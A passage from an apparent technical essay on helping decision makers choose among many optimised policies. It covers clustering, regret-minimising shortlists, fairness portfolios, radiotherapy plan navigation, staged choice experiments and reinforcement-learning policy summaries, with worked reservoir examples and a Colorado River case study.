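All of these groups are based on scores, so a group can mix policies that behave very differently, as in the submarine example. Osika and colleagues note that good clusters of actions may not match good clusters of results. They describe a method by Ulrich (2013) that uses two-objective optimisation to look for groups that are compact and well separated in both actions and results. Grouping the options can therefore produce another set of trade-offs, and the analyst has to choose a compromise.

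An analyst can compare the behaviour of dam policies by looking at the water releases each one produces. This is harder with a policy learned by reinforcement learning, which may be a neural network with no readable rules. Mone and colleagues describe a method by Osika and others that extracts video highlights and a numerical summary of each policy's behaviour, then clusters the policies by both behaviour and scores. A reviewer can then watch clips of what each group does instead of relying on its average results.

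Mone and colleagues describe a newer method that learns to distinguish policies directly from sequences of situations and actions, so nobody has to label the behaviours beforehand. Their own method can show that policies with similar scores behave differently, but not whether the difference matters, because that depends on what people want. For example, two policies that open different gates of the same dam might differ in every action and have the same effect on everyone downstream.

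### The Colorado River after 2026

Researchers tried several of these methods on the Colorado River before the US government chose its new rules. Bonham's (2023) University of Colorado dissertation, *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses 463 policies for Lake Mead that the Bureau of Reclamation provided. An evolutionary algorithm had produced them by repeatedly running the bureau's river model. Each policy sets the lake levels at which deliveries to Arizona, Nevada and California are cut, and the size of each cut. The algorithm scored the policies on eight objectives, including how often the lakes fall too low and how large, frequent and long the cuts are, and no policy in the set dominates another.

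Bonham used a five-by-three self-organising map to sort the 463 policies into 15 groups. To choose the size, he tested 1,000 combinations of map sizes and settings, checking how well each cell's typical scores matched its policies and whether similar policies landed in neighbouring cells. Larger maps fitted only slightly better than the 15-cell map, and smaller ones fitted much worse. Earlier maps of this kind often had several hundred cells, but Bonham wanted the smallest adequate map because people had to compare the groups.

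The map made the main trade-offs easy to see. From left to right, the lakes stay fuller but the cuts get larger on average. From bottom to top, the cuts become less frequent and shorter, but the worst cut gets larger.

Bonham then imagined two negotiators. One wanted reliable deliveries, with average cuts below 600,000 acre-feet (about 740 million cubic metres) a year and fewer than ten years of cuts in a row. The other wanted to keep Lake Mead and Lake Powell above critical levels nearly all the time. He had simulated every policy in 500 possible futures, and for each negotiator he scored each group by the average share of futures in which its policies met that negotiator's conditions. One group suited both negotiators, scoring above 70% for each, and he narrowed the negotiation to five groups that neither found unacceptable.

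These five groups still contained too many policies to compare one by one. Bonham notes that some groups held more than nine, the upper limit he takes from Miller and other psychologists. Grouping gave the negotiators a place to start, but they would have needed to filter the policies again to reach a decision.

The groups also show that very different actions can satisfy the same person. Some groups that did well for the delivery negotiator make cuts of at most about 650,000 acre-feet, and only when Lake Mead is nearly drained. Others start with cuts of 1.4 to 1.7 million acre-feet while the lake is much higher. A negotiator who saw only the delivery score might treat these groups as interchangeable, even though the difference would matter to a farmer or a marina owner.

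In another demonstration, Bonham reduced the same 463 policies without grouping them. He set three conditions, one for the level of each lake and one for the average cut. He kept the 14 policies that met each condition in at least 70% of futures and that no other policy dominated on these conditions. Part of the drop came from using three measures instead of eight, since fewer policies remain undominated when there are fewer objectives. He then looked at the worst cut in any future, a measure he hadn't used before, and removed five policies with much more severe cuts than the others. From the remaining nine he picked four: one that favoured storage, one with small average cuts and two in between.

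The 14 policies had looked fine until he checked a new measure. The order of the steps matters because the 449 policies already removed may have included one that would have done well on the worst cut.

Neither demonstration produced the alternatives in the government's formal review. The 463 policies vary only the cuts at Lake Mead. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, each formal alternative had to cover those cuts as well as the coordination of Lake Powell with Lake Mead, the storage of water that users conserve, and measures upstream of Lake Powell. An algorithm that searched only the cuts therefore couldn't supply a complete plan.

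The research did influence the tools. Bonham reported that the bureau was adapting his app for comparing policies, and the bureau's web tool offered the same kind of analysis to the public. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft study, the tool came loaded with hundreds of strategies. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 more strategies. The tool played a major role in designing the cuts and Lake Powell releases in the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative. It also helped three federal agencies agree on goals for Lake Powell that shaped the Enhanced Coordination alternative.

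The bureau had only five alternatives in the draft review, including one of taking no new action, and six in the final one, so it could study each in much more detail. It ran each draft alternative through 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the lakes. It used separate models for matters such as electricity, water temperature, fish and dust, and carried out more than 100 analyses covering 17 kinds of resource. Experts met three to six times on each resource to decide what counted as acceptable performance. The bureau could hardly have done all that for 463 policies, or for the 500-odd strategies that users eventually entered.

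## Choosing a few options to stand for the whole pool

After sorting policies into groups, somebody has to decide which ones the official will see. A program can choose the k policies that minimise what the official loses by not seeing the others. The result depends on how the program measures that loss. Four common measures produce four different lists of three from the six reservoir policies, which appear again below with scores from 0 (worst of the six) to 1 (best).

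| Policy | Flood | Water | Power | Value to the official ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 115 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 121 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 122 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 128 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 115 |
| G | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 120 |

| Measure | List of three |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest representative | A, C, G (tied with seven other lists) |
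| Hypervolume covered | A, C, E |
| Largest regret over many preferences | A, E, G |
| Relevance minus similarity | C, E, G |

### Distance to the nearest representative

The simplest idea is that no policy should be far from one that the official sees. If d(x, s) is the distance between the scores of policies x and s, the k-centre problem is to choose a short list S of k policies that minimises

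max over x in the pool of (min over s in S of d(x, s)).

A greedy algorithm picks any policy as the first representative, then keeps adding the policy farthest from its nearest representative. Starting from C, it adds G, at a distance of 0.90, and then A, which is 0.75 from its nearest representative. The farthest remaining policy is then F, 0.54 from A, and no other set of three representatives makes this largest distance smaller.

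The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best list, but the largest distance from any policy to its nearest representative is never more than 2r, where r is that distance for the best list. Suppose some policy were more than 2r from everything on the greedy list. That policy and the k on the list would be k + 1 policies, all more than 2r from each other. But the best list has only k representatives, so at least two of these policies would be within r of the same representative and therefore at most 2r apart, which is a contradiction.

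For the reservoir, all eight lists with one policy from each of the three groups (A or F, B or G, C or E) score 0.54, because the measure doesn't account for which policy in a pair is better. The list A, C, G leaves out E because C is close to it, but the official would lose $6 million a year by taking C instead of E.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume gives more credit to high scores. Each policy covers a box stretching from a reference point to its own scores, which contains every combination of scores that the policy matches or beats. The hypervolume of a list is the volume that its boxes cover together:

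H(S) = volume of the union, over s in S, of the box from the reference point to s.

With the reference point at the worst score on every objective, E alone covers a volume of 0.40 × 0.85 × 1.00 = 0.34. Adding C raises this to 0.41, and then adding A raises it to 0.42, the total for all six policies. B, F and G add nothing because each scores zero on one objective, so its box has no volume.

An official who cares mainly about water would want to see B or G. Analysts often move the reference point further out so that extreme policies contribute some volume. Moving it down by the full range of every objective does this for B, F and G, but the best three are still A, C and E.

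### Regret over a family of preferences

Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010) start from the official's preferences instead of the geometry. In *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, they ask how disappointed a person could be after seeing k items instead of the whole database, without asking the person what they want. For a preference u and a pool D, the regret ratio is

1 − (highest u in S) / (highest u in D),

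and the aim is to make the largest regret ratio over a whole family of preferences as small as possible. The usual family is every weighted sum of the scores with weights of zero or more. Here are the best lists for the reservoir.

| Policies on the list (k) | Best list | Largest regret ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 46% |
| 2 | A, E | 15% |
| 3 | A, E, G | 9% |
| 4 | A, E, F, G | 0% |

C is the best policy to show alone, but it isn't in any of the best longer lists, because either A or E scores higher whatever the weights. An analyst therefore can't always build the best list of two by adding a policy to the best list of one.

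Leaving C off the list also depends on the assumption that preferences are weighted sums. An official who wants to avoid a very low score on any criterion would choose C, whose lowest score is 0.54, compared with 0.40 for E and 0.11 for A. A list with zero regret for one family of preferences can still omit the option that someone with a different kind of preference would choose.

The 15% for A and E is the loss to an official who cares only about water and must settle for E instead of G. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) objects that judging by the worst case counts improbable preferences as heavily as common ones, and proposes minimising the average regret ratio instead. If every combination of weights is equally likely, about 92% of officials would have A or E as their favourite, and the average regret ratio is about 0.4%.

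An analyst can also set the largest acceptable loss and look for the shortest list that stays within it. *GRMR* (2020) studies this problem. Here, a limit of 20% requires two policies, 10% requires three, and zero requires four. These percentages depend on where zero lies on each scale, so the analyst should explain the scale too.

The size of the pool may matter less than expected. *Understanding the compromise between skyline and ranking queries* (2022) notes that the number of options selected (k) and the number of objectives are enough to bound the largest regret ratio. A pool of 20,000 policies therefore doesn't necessarily need a longer list than a pool of 200.

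Finding the best list is harder. A computer can check all of the roughly 300 million ways to choose 6 policies from 80, but there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose 6 from the 2,500 Nechí policies. *GRMR* proves that its version of the problem is NP-hard with three or more objectives, so nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every large pool. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a looser goal, where the list only has to come close to the person's k-th favourite in the pool. In practice, programs use approximations.

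### Relevance and diversity

Sometimes the analyst has a rough idea of what the official wants. Maximal marginal relevance, a method from search engines, builds a list one option at a time by picking the x with the highest value of

λ × relevance(x) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of x to the most similar option already on the list).

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. For the reservoir, let relevance be the official's rough value, rescaled so that E gets 1 and A and F get 0. Let the similarity of two policies be 1 minus their distance as a fraction of the largest distance in the pool. At λ = 0.5, the method picks E, then G, then C. G comes before C, the second most valuable policy, because C resembles E. At λ = 1, only relevance matters and the list is E, C and B. At λ = 0.25, it is E, A and G.

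This method suits an official whose prices are roughly right. If they are badly wrong, a high λ fills the list with variations on the wrong policy.

Hypervolume is submodular, which means that an option never adds more to a list than it would add to a shorter list contained in it. C adds 0.22 to an empty list but only 0.07 to a list that already has E. When a measure is submodular and adding an option never lowers it, repeatedly picking the option that adds the most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

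To see why, compare the greedy list at any step with the best list of k options. Adding all k options from the best list would close the gap between the two, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy algorithm picks an option at least that helpful, so after k picks the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is below 1/e.

The guarantee doesn't extend to maximal marginal relevance, because its penalty for similarity means that adding an option can lower the list's score. An analyst who wants the guarantee can reward coverage instead. The program measures how similar each policy in the pool is to its closest representative on the list, then adds up these similarities and the relevance of the listed policies.

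All of this assumes that the program has the complete pool. *Learning to Screen* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2019) considers a firm that sees job candidates one at a time and must immediately decide whether to interview each one. For a single job and 200 candidates in random order, the method skips the first 10 and then interviews everyone who looks better than all earlier candidates. The firm interviews about three candidates on average, and the best candidate is among them 95% of the time. If the firm can learn from an earlier round of applicants, the number of interviews grows much more slowly as the firm demands more certainty. An AI system could use the same approach to screen plans as it generates them, but only if it could score them accurately.

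### Knee points

Some analysts show mainly the knee points of the Pareto set, where a small gain on one objective requires a large sacrifice on another. E is the knee of the six policies. Moving from E to G raises the share of water demand met from 96% to 98%, but reduces power by 90 GWh and adds $1 million of flood damage. On the 0-to-1 scales, moving from E to any other policy loses more than it gains.

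The argument for choosing knees is that most people would stop there. This assumes that their exchange rates between objectives are close to those built into the scales. An official who counted each dollar of flood damage ten times would value A at 79 and E at 65, so a sacrifice that looks large on the chart would be worth making. Knees are good candidates for a short list, but a list of only knees leaves out the policies that people with strong priorities would choose.

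### Portfolios for different ideas of fairness

Some disagreements are about how to combine the interests of different groups. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build short lists for this case. They use p-means, a family of formulas that combine the benefits x₁ to x_N of N groups into one number:

f(x, p) = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. As p falls towards −∞, the result approaches the benefit of the worst-off group. Suppose policy H gives the farms, the town and the people on the flood plain benefits of 9, 9 and 3, while policy J gives them 6, 6 and 5.

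| p | Policy H | Policy J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **7.00** | 5.67 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | **6.24** | 5.65 |
| −1 | 5.40 | **5.63** |
| −∞ (worst-off group) | 3.00 | **5.00** |

An official may not know which p reflects their idea of fairness. Kim and colleagues therefore look for an α-approximate portfolio, a list of policies in which, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy achieves at least α times the best possible value. Policy J alone is enough for α = 0.80, because even at p = 1 it achieves 81% of policy H's value. For α = 0.90, the list must include both J and H.

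Their algorithm moves up the scale of p and adds a policy only when the previous one is no longer good enough.

1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α) and add the best policy there. This policy is good enough for every lower p.
2. Set a to the current p and b to 1. If the policy's value at a is at least α times the best possible value at b, it is good enough all the way from a to b, so go to step 4.
3. Otherwise find the midpoint q of a and b. If the policy's value at a is at least √α times the best possible value at q, move a up to q. If not, move b down to q. Then repeat the check in step 2.
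4. Make b the new p. If it is below 1, add the best policy there and return to step 2.

The check works because a p-mean never falls as p rises. For any p between a and b, the policy's value is at least its value at a, and the best possible value is at most the best possible value at b. For H and J with α = 0.90, the algorithm starts at p = −10.4 and adds J. The check shows that J is good enough up to about p = −0.07, so the algorithm then adds H, which covers the rest.

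The number of policies is at most 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α), which is O(ln κ / ln(1/α)), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The limit holds because each search, except possibly the last, raises the best possible value by a factor of at least 1/√α, and the total rise can't exceed κ. If κ = 10, the limit is 10 policies for α = 0.60 and 44 for α = 0.90. It doesn't depend on the size of the pool or the number of groups.

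Kim and colleagues tested the method on data from ARMMAN, a charity in India that sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and mothers. Each week, health workers can phone only some of these women to encourage them to keep listening, and a policy decides whom to call. A tool based on a language model turned different priorities, such as reaching older or poorer women, into 200 reward functions, and each function produced one policy. The simulation covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks.

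With α = 0.60, the algorithm returned three policies, which benefited women of different ages and education levels to different degrees. Staff could compare who would gain under each policy instead of choosing a value of p in the abstract.

The researchers also tested portfolios of different sizes over a fine grid of p values. The table shows the worst result over the grid, as a share of the best possible value. The disaster example simulates an agency dividing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods.

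| Policies in the portfolio | Health calls | Health calls, policies picked at random | Disaster aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.479 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.545 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.589 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.625 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.667 | – |

Seven policies chosen at random did worse than one chosen well. In a third test, with a simulated taxi, quality sometimes fell as the portfolio grew, from 0.97 with three policies to 0.87 with eight. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training, which sometimes keeps the algorithm from finding the best policy for a given p.

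Finding a perfect seven-policy portfolio for the health calls required solving for the best policy 69 times. Repeatedly splitting the range of p where coverage looks worst reached 0.990 after only seven solves.

The p-mean does not depend on which group gets which benefit. Benefits of 9, 9 and 3 have the same p-mean as 3, 9 and 9, even though the flood plain is worst off in the first case and the farms in the second. In the health example, one policy is within 8% of the best for every p, so by this measure there is little reason to show a second. Staff who care whether older or younger women benefit would still want to see more policies.

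### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners have used such collections on real patients for years. They must give a tumour a high dose of radiation while protecting the organs around it, and these goals conflict. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews an approach in which a program computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans and a doctor or planner explores the trade-offs among them for each patient.

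In their conference abstract *How many plans are required to represent Pareto surfaces*, Craft and Thomas Bortfeld studied how many plans the program needs to compute for pancreas, prostate and brain cases with 3 to 10 objectives. After about 40 plans, each new one was very close to an average of earlier ones. In *Calculating and controlling the error of discrete representations of Pareto surfaces*, Craft (2009) found that, for up to five objectives, the number of plans needed grew at most linearly with the number of objectives. Forty is only a rough threshold. For problems with five to ten objectives, researchers have found errors above 10% with fewer than about 20 plans, and needed up to about 75 plans to get below 5%.

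These numbers are small because planners can average plans. Suppose one plan gives a salivary gland 20 gray (the unit of radiation dose) and the larynx 40, while another gives each of them 30. Mixing the beams equally gives the gland 25 and the larynx 35. A few plans can therefore stand for all the mixtures between them, at least until the software converts the beams into instructions for the machine. A reservoir official usually can't average options this way, because averaging the release rules of A and E might not produce the average of their results. The figure of 40 plans therefore doesn't carry over to dams.

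Reviewers explore the 40 plans with sliders instead of comparing them side by side. Software such as Eclipse, a commercial planning system, shows a slider for each objective. Moving a slider improves that objective, and the program immediately updates the dose picture and the range left on the other sliders. The program interpolates between the stored plans so that the transitions are smooth (Bokrantz, 2012).

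In *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) used Eclipse to replan treatment for ten patients with throat cancer. The system computes 3N + 1 plans for N objectives, so their 15 objectives required 46 plans. They used only nine of the sliders, and finding a plan took 27 minutes on average. The new plans reduced the average dose to two groups of swallowing muscles by 2.0 and 3.4 gray compared with the patients' original plans, but covered the target less evenly. No oncologist reviewed the new plans.

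The collection itself proved unreliable. Howard and colleagues generated it ten times for one patient with identical settings. In seven runs the planner could meet a dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles, but in the other three no plan in the collection met it. For another patient, converting the chosen plan into one the machine could deliver pushed the dose to the spinal canal over its limit, so the planner had to start again. Even if a collection covers everything the optimiser found, the optimiser may have missed something, and the scores may change later.

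There is good evidence that sliders save time. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011) found shorter planning times and better plans in a study of only ten patients with brain or pancreatic cancer.

The final plan also depends on who moves the sliders. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (2017), Müller, Shih and colleagues let doctors explore the collections themselves. According to Howard and colleagues, this and a later study showed that doctors treating prostate cancer would give up more target coverage to protect the rectum than physicists or planners would. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* adds that results vary with the physician's experience, and that inexperienced physicians find the task particularly demanding.

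Some newer systems skip the exploration. Huang and colleagues compute the collection for patients with prostate cancer, but automatically take the plan that weights every objective equally and then refine it. In an early test, four planners each rated ten of these plans and judged 82.5% acceptable, some with minor changes. The team then used the tool for 41 patients, and planners spent a median of 10 minutes improving each plan. The one prostate plan that had to be started over was for a patient with an artificial hip, which the tool's fixed beam arrangement didn't suit.

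*Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton Arc Therapy* describes another approach that also produces a single plan. Specialists write a ranked list of goals for a whole population of patients, and the program applies it to each patient. In both systems, people settle most of the trade-offs before they see a patient's options. This seems reasonable for routine prostate cases, because planners know roughly what they want and can correct the result.

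Other researchers want more plans. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) aim to compute hundreds while the patient waits, so that planners can explore the trade-offs immediately.

### When the pool needs more options than a person can compare

These methods can show how many options it takes to cover a pool. That number depends on the objectives, the range of preferences and the loss an analyst will accept, not on the reviewer's time or judgement noise, which limit how many options they can compare. For the reservoir, four policies cover all six with no regret, and the hurried official from the earlier model could compare seven. But if 40 policies were needed, that official wouldn't have time to study them, whichever optimisation method was used.

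One response is to accept a larger loss. Cutting the reservoir list from four policies to two raises the largest regret ratio from zero to 15%, but the average rises only to about 0.4%. Many officials would accept that, as long as the analyst told them which preferences the shorter list serves badly.

It may be better to narrow the range of preferences first. Suppose the official can't set exact weights but is sure that each objective deserves at least 15% of the total weight on the 0-to-1 scales. F and G then never come first, so the list halves to A and E, which cover the pool with no regret. Setting a rough minimum is much easier than setting exact weights, though a wrong answer could remove the best policy.

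If the list is still too long, the official can look at it in stages. For example, they might choose E from A, E and G, and then ask to see C, the policy closest to E.

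## Showing more options than can be compared at once

A reviewer who goes through a list in stages never has to compare all the options at once, so a longer list may become manageable. How much this helps depends on the procedure, because some procedures cause errors of their own.

### Choosing in rounds

In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014) tested three ways of choosing among 16 options. They used the card game from their earlier work on set size, this time with a $25 prize. The best option had about an 80% chance of paying out, and the worst about 34%.

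In one procedure, participants saw all 16 options together. In sequential elimination, they chose one of four options, then compared it with three new ones, and so on for five rounds in total. In the tournament, they chose one option from each of four groups of four, then chose among the four winners. All 111 participants used each procedure once, in random order and with slightly different decks.

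| | All at once | Sequential elimination | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best of the 16 | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Average chance of payment lost, compared with the best option | 14 points | 14 points | 12 points |
| Average time spent deciding | 89 seconds | 124 seconds | 142 seconds |

The tournament raised the chance of picking the best option by about half, while elimination made almost no difference. But the tournament reduced the value lost by only two percentage points, or 50 cents of a $25 prize.

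Both staged procedures show four options in each of five rounds, so the number on the screen can't explain why one worked better. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. In a tournament, the best option has to win two rounds. Under elimination, it has to win every round from the one in which it first appears, which could mean five. If people pick the best of any four options with probability p, and their errors in different rounds are independent, they find the best of the 16 with probability

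- p² in the tournament
- (4/16)p⁵ + (3/16)(p⁴ + p³ + p² + p) under elimination.

Participants picked the best of four options 48% of the time in the tournament and 46% of the time under elimination. If errors in each round were independent, participants would have found the best option overall 23% and 16% of the time, respectively. They did much better than that with both methods, so independent errors can't fully explain the results.

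Besedeš and colleagues also found a status quo bias, a tendency to stick with an option already chosen. Under elimination, people were about as likely to pick an earlier choice with a 70% chance of paying as a new option with an 80% chance. The tournament avoids this bias because, in each round, the person has previously chosen either all of the options or none of them. A common way of reviewing a pile of policies, keeping a favourite and comparing each new one with it, is open to the same bias.

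People also spent more time on the tournament than on the full list, which may have helped. But they spent nearly as long on elimination, with little benefit.

The tournament worked best, but people disliked it. Of the 111 participants, 56 ranked it last and 59 preferred to see everything at once. Even among the 30 who had clearly done best in the tournament, 73% preferred the full list. An official's preference may therefore be a poor guide to which format will help them choose well.

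### Sixteen reservoir policies

Suppose the reservoir official has 16 policies to compare, each with three scores. Showing them all at once presents 48 scores and 120 possible pairs. In a tournament with four groups of four and a final of four, the official sees 12 scores at a time, and the five rounds contain only 30 pairs.

A tournament also lets the official spend more time on the policies that look promising. For example, the careful official from the earlier model has judgement noise with a variance of 0.1 after a whole day on one policy. In the tournament, this official spends half the day on the four groups and half on the final.

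1. In the first half, each policy gets 1/32 of a day, so the noise variance is 3.2. The group winners have an average true value of 1.03 / √4.2, or 0.50.
2. In the second half, each of the four finalists gets another 1/8 of a day, which gives a new estimate with a noise variance of 0.8.
3. The official combines the two estimates for each finalist, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and picks the highest. The average true value of the pick is about 1.22.

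Splitting the day evenly among all 16 policies would give 1.10, the same as the best even split, which covers 13. At $5 million per standard deviation, the tournament gains about $0.6 million a year over either split. The official therefore does better comparing 16 policies in two stages than comparing any number in one, at least if they judge the finalists without favouritism.

The experiment grouped options at random, but an analyst could group similar policies together. A mistake in the first round would then do little harm, because the wrong winner would be nearly as good as the right one. The final would also include four different kinds of policy. But if the two best policies were in the same group, only one could reach the final.

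### Labelled groups

Groups can also have names, so that the official can go straight to the ones that sound relevant. *From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023), a review of visualisation tools for decision making, notes that decision makers often do something similar themselves, sorting complex information into categories to reduce mental effort.

A poor label can hide a good option. Clustering put the six reservoir policies into three pairs, which an analyst might label "flood control" (A and F), "water supply" (B and G) and "power" (C and E). An official who cares most about water opens the "water supply" group and picks B, which meets 97% of demand and is worth $121 million a year by the official's own prices. Policy E meets 96% of demand and is worth $128 million, but the official never sees it because it is labeled "power".

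A label that gives the range of every score would help, such as "92–96% of demand, 360–390 GWh, $6–7 million of flood damage" for the third group. The official could also run a tournament, choosing one policy from each group and then comparing the winners. That takes longer than opening a single group, but the official doesn't rule out any policy based on a label alone.

### Questions in place of a list

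In interactive optimisation, the program shows the official a few options at a time instead of a complete list. The official picks a favourite, and the program uses that choice to update its estimate of what the official wants and then selects the next few options.

Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, describe a simple version called the Choice Perceptron. It gives each objective a weight and updates the weights after every answer:

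new weights = old weights + step size × (scores of the chosen option − average scores of the rejected options).

Each question includes the option that scores highest under the current weights. The program picks the others partly for their high scores and partly for how much they differ from the first. Difference counts for more in the early questions, when the program has little information.

As an example of one step, suppose each question shows two of the six policies, scored from 0 to 1 as before. All the weights start at 1, and the step size is 1. E has the highest total and A differs from it most, so the program asks the official to choose between them. The official is worried about floods and picks A.

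| | Flood | Water | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's scores minus E's | +0.60 | −0.62 | −0.89 |
| New weights | 1.60 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

A now has the highest weighted score. If the program doesn't repeat E, the official next chooses between A and C. The first answer reduced the weight on power to almost zero, but the official may still care about power, so the program needs more answers to correct the weights.

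Dragone and colleagues prove that the average regret after T questions stays below a limit whose main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving that term takes four times as many questions. The method also assumes that preferences are weighted sums, so the program can't learn that an official likes C best for its balance.

Showing more options per question usually teaches the program more and makes it less likely that all of them are poor. But the program has to find a larger set of good options each time, and the person has to compare them. When Dragone and colleagues tested the method on choosing the parts of a computer, three options per question worked better than two. Three also worked better than two for planning trips among ten cities, where each trip had 127 features. In that second test, four did better than three for about 40 questions, then considerably worse, possibly because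 the program had only 20 seconds to find each set, but allowing 60 seconds didn't help.

They suggest showing four or five options when the options are small and easy for the program to select, and two or three when they are large. By this rule, the official could compare four or five policies if each is described by three scores, but only two or three if each is described by its full operating rules and thirty years of results.

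This is weak evidence about people, because all the users were simulated. They picked options using a logit formula, with the same error parameter however many options they saw, so they couldn't get tired or overloaded. The experiments also used at most four options per question, so the suggestion of five is an extrapolation. The trip planner asked 100 questions, which is probably more than most officials would answer.

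### Tables and plots

A table works well for the six policies, which have 18 scores in total. A table of 80 policies would have 240 scores, and a plot might make the pattern easier to see.

A scatterplot shows each policy as a dot, positioned by its scores on two objectives. Gao, Nie and Li (2019), in *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation*, explain that an ordinary scatterplot works only for two or three objectives. For more, an analyst can draw one plot for each pair of objectives, which takes m(m − 1)/2 plots for m objectives. Eight objectives need 28 plots, and the official would have to find the same policy in all of them.

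A parallel coordinates plot has one vertical axis per objective and shows each policy as a line across the axes. If the flood and water axes are next to each other, A's line drops from 1.00 to 0.23 while G's climbs from 0.20 to 1.00. The lines cross, which shows that the two objectives conflict. This is easy to read with six policies, but 80 lines would overlap too much to follow. The order of the axes matters too, since only neighbouring objectives are easy to compare.

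Each format has obvious uses, but there is little evidence about which leads to better choices. Gao and colleagues compared six kinds of plot, including parallel coordinates and heatmaps, on test problems with up to 15 objectives, and concluded that no single kind shows everything. But they relied on their own inspection of the plots, and mainly judged how well each one showed the shape of the Pareto set. A plot could do that well and still be a poor way to choose a policy.

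Oral and colleagues cite a survey that found researchers had not evaluated visualisation tools on how well they support decisions. In their own review of 88 papers, they found that most tools show the options and criteria clearly, but few help people express or work out their preferences. They also report that decision makers dislike plots that compress many objectives into two dimensions, because they can't read off an option's actual scores.

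The effect of adding pictures in the drone experiment suggests that the display can matter, but it doesn't show whether an official should use a table, a scatterplot or parallel coordinates. A cautious analyst could use a plot to help the official find interesting policies, then a table to compare the few that remain.

### Showing what a policy does

Scores don't show how a policy behaves on a particular day, and nobody can watch thirty simulated years for each one. Researchers have therefore developed policy summaries, which show a small number of selected moments. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS that picks moments when the choice of action matters most. The importance of a situation s is

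I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent, the AI system following the policy, expects after taking action a. Here are two made-up situations at the reservoir.

| Situation | Q if it releases little | Q if it releases some | Q if it releases a lot | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dry day | 50 | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| Full lake, storm tomorrow | −30 | 20 | 45 | 75 |

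The program would skip the dry day and make a short clip of what happens before, during and after the decision made the day before the storm. A variant also skips situations that closely resemble ones already in the summary, so the official doesn't watch five similar storms.

The importance depends on the agent's own estimates, so if the agent wrongly predicts that a release will be harmless, the summary may leave out the moment the official needs to see.

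Septon and colleagues tested summaries with 127 people watching a driving simulation and 159 watching Pacman. The agents had different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, and participants had to identify each agent's top priority. Clips of important moments helped more than randomly chosen clips in Pacman, but not in the driving simulation. Reward decomposition, which uses bars to show how much each goal contributes to the reward the agent expects, helped in both. For the reservoir, the bars might show that a policy releases water before a storm mainly to prevent flooding, even though this loses some power.

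Understanding one policy is also different from choosing between two. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to identify the better of two agents. They generally, but not always, did better with clips of situations where the two agents would act differently. This suggests that an official comparing A with C should watch the days on which their releases differ most, rather than a separate summary of each. But six policies make 15 pairs, so this method works best for the last two or three.

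Researchers have paid little attention to policy summaries that compare policies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, Saulières (2026) found 29 works on policy summaries, only two of which compare policies.

Viewers of clips also have to work out the general pattern themselves. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), viewers sometimes couldn't tell which behaviour a clip was meant to highlight, so the researchers added fades around the important moment. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes a harder test, in which people saw a summary and then predicted what the agent would do in situations the summary left out. An official has to make similar predictions, because future weather won't exactly match any clip.

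A written summary can describe the pattern directly. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded 50 runs of each agent in simple grid-based games, converted them into text and had a language model summarise the agent's behaviour. The summaries largely agreed with those of six experts. People preferred them to clips and identified agents at least as well with them. A reservoir is much more complicated than these games, though, and a fluent summary could miss a rare disaster.

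Summaries can also help people understand what several agents do together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarised which robots in a team did which tasks, and in what order. With these summaries, twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate diagram for each robot. They took about as long either way.

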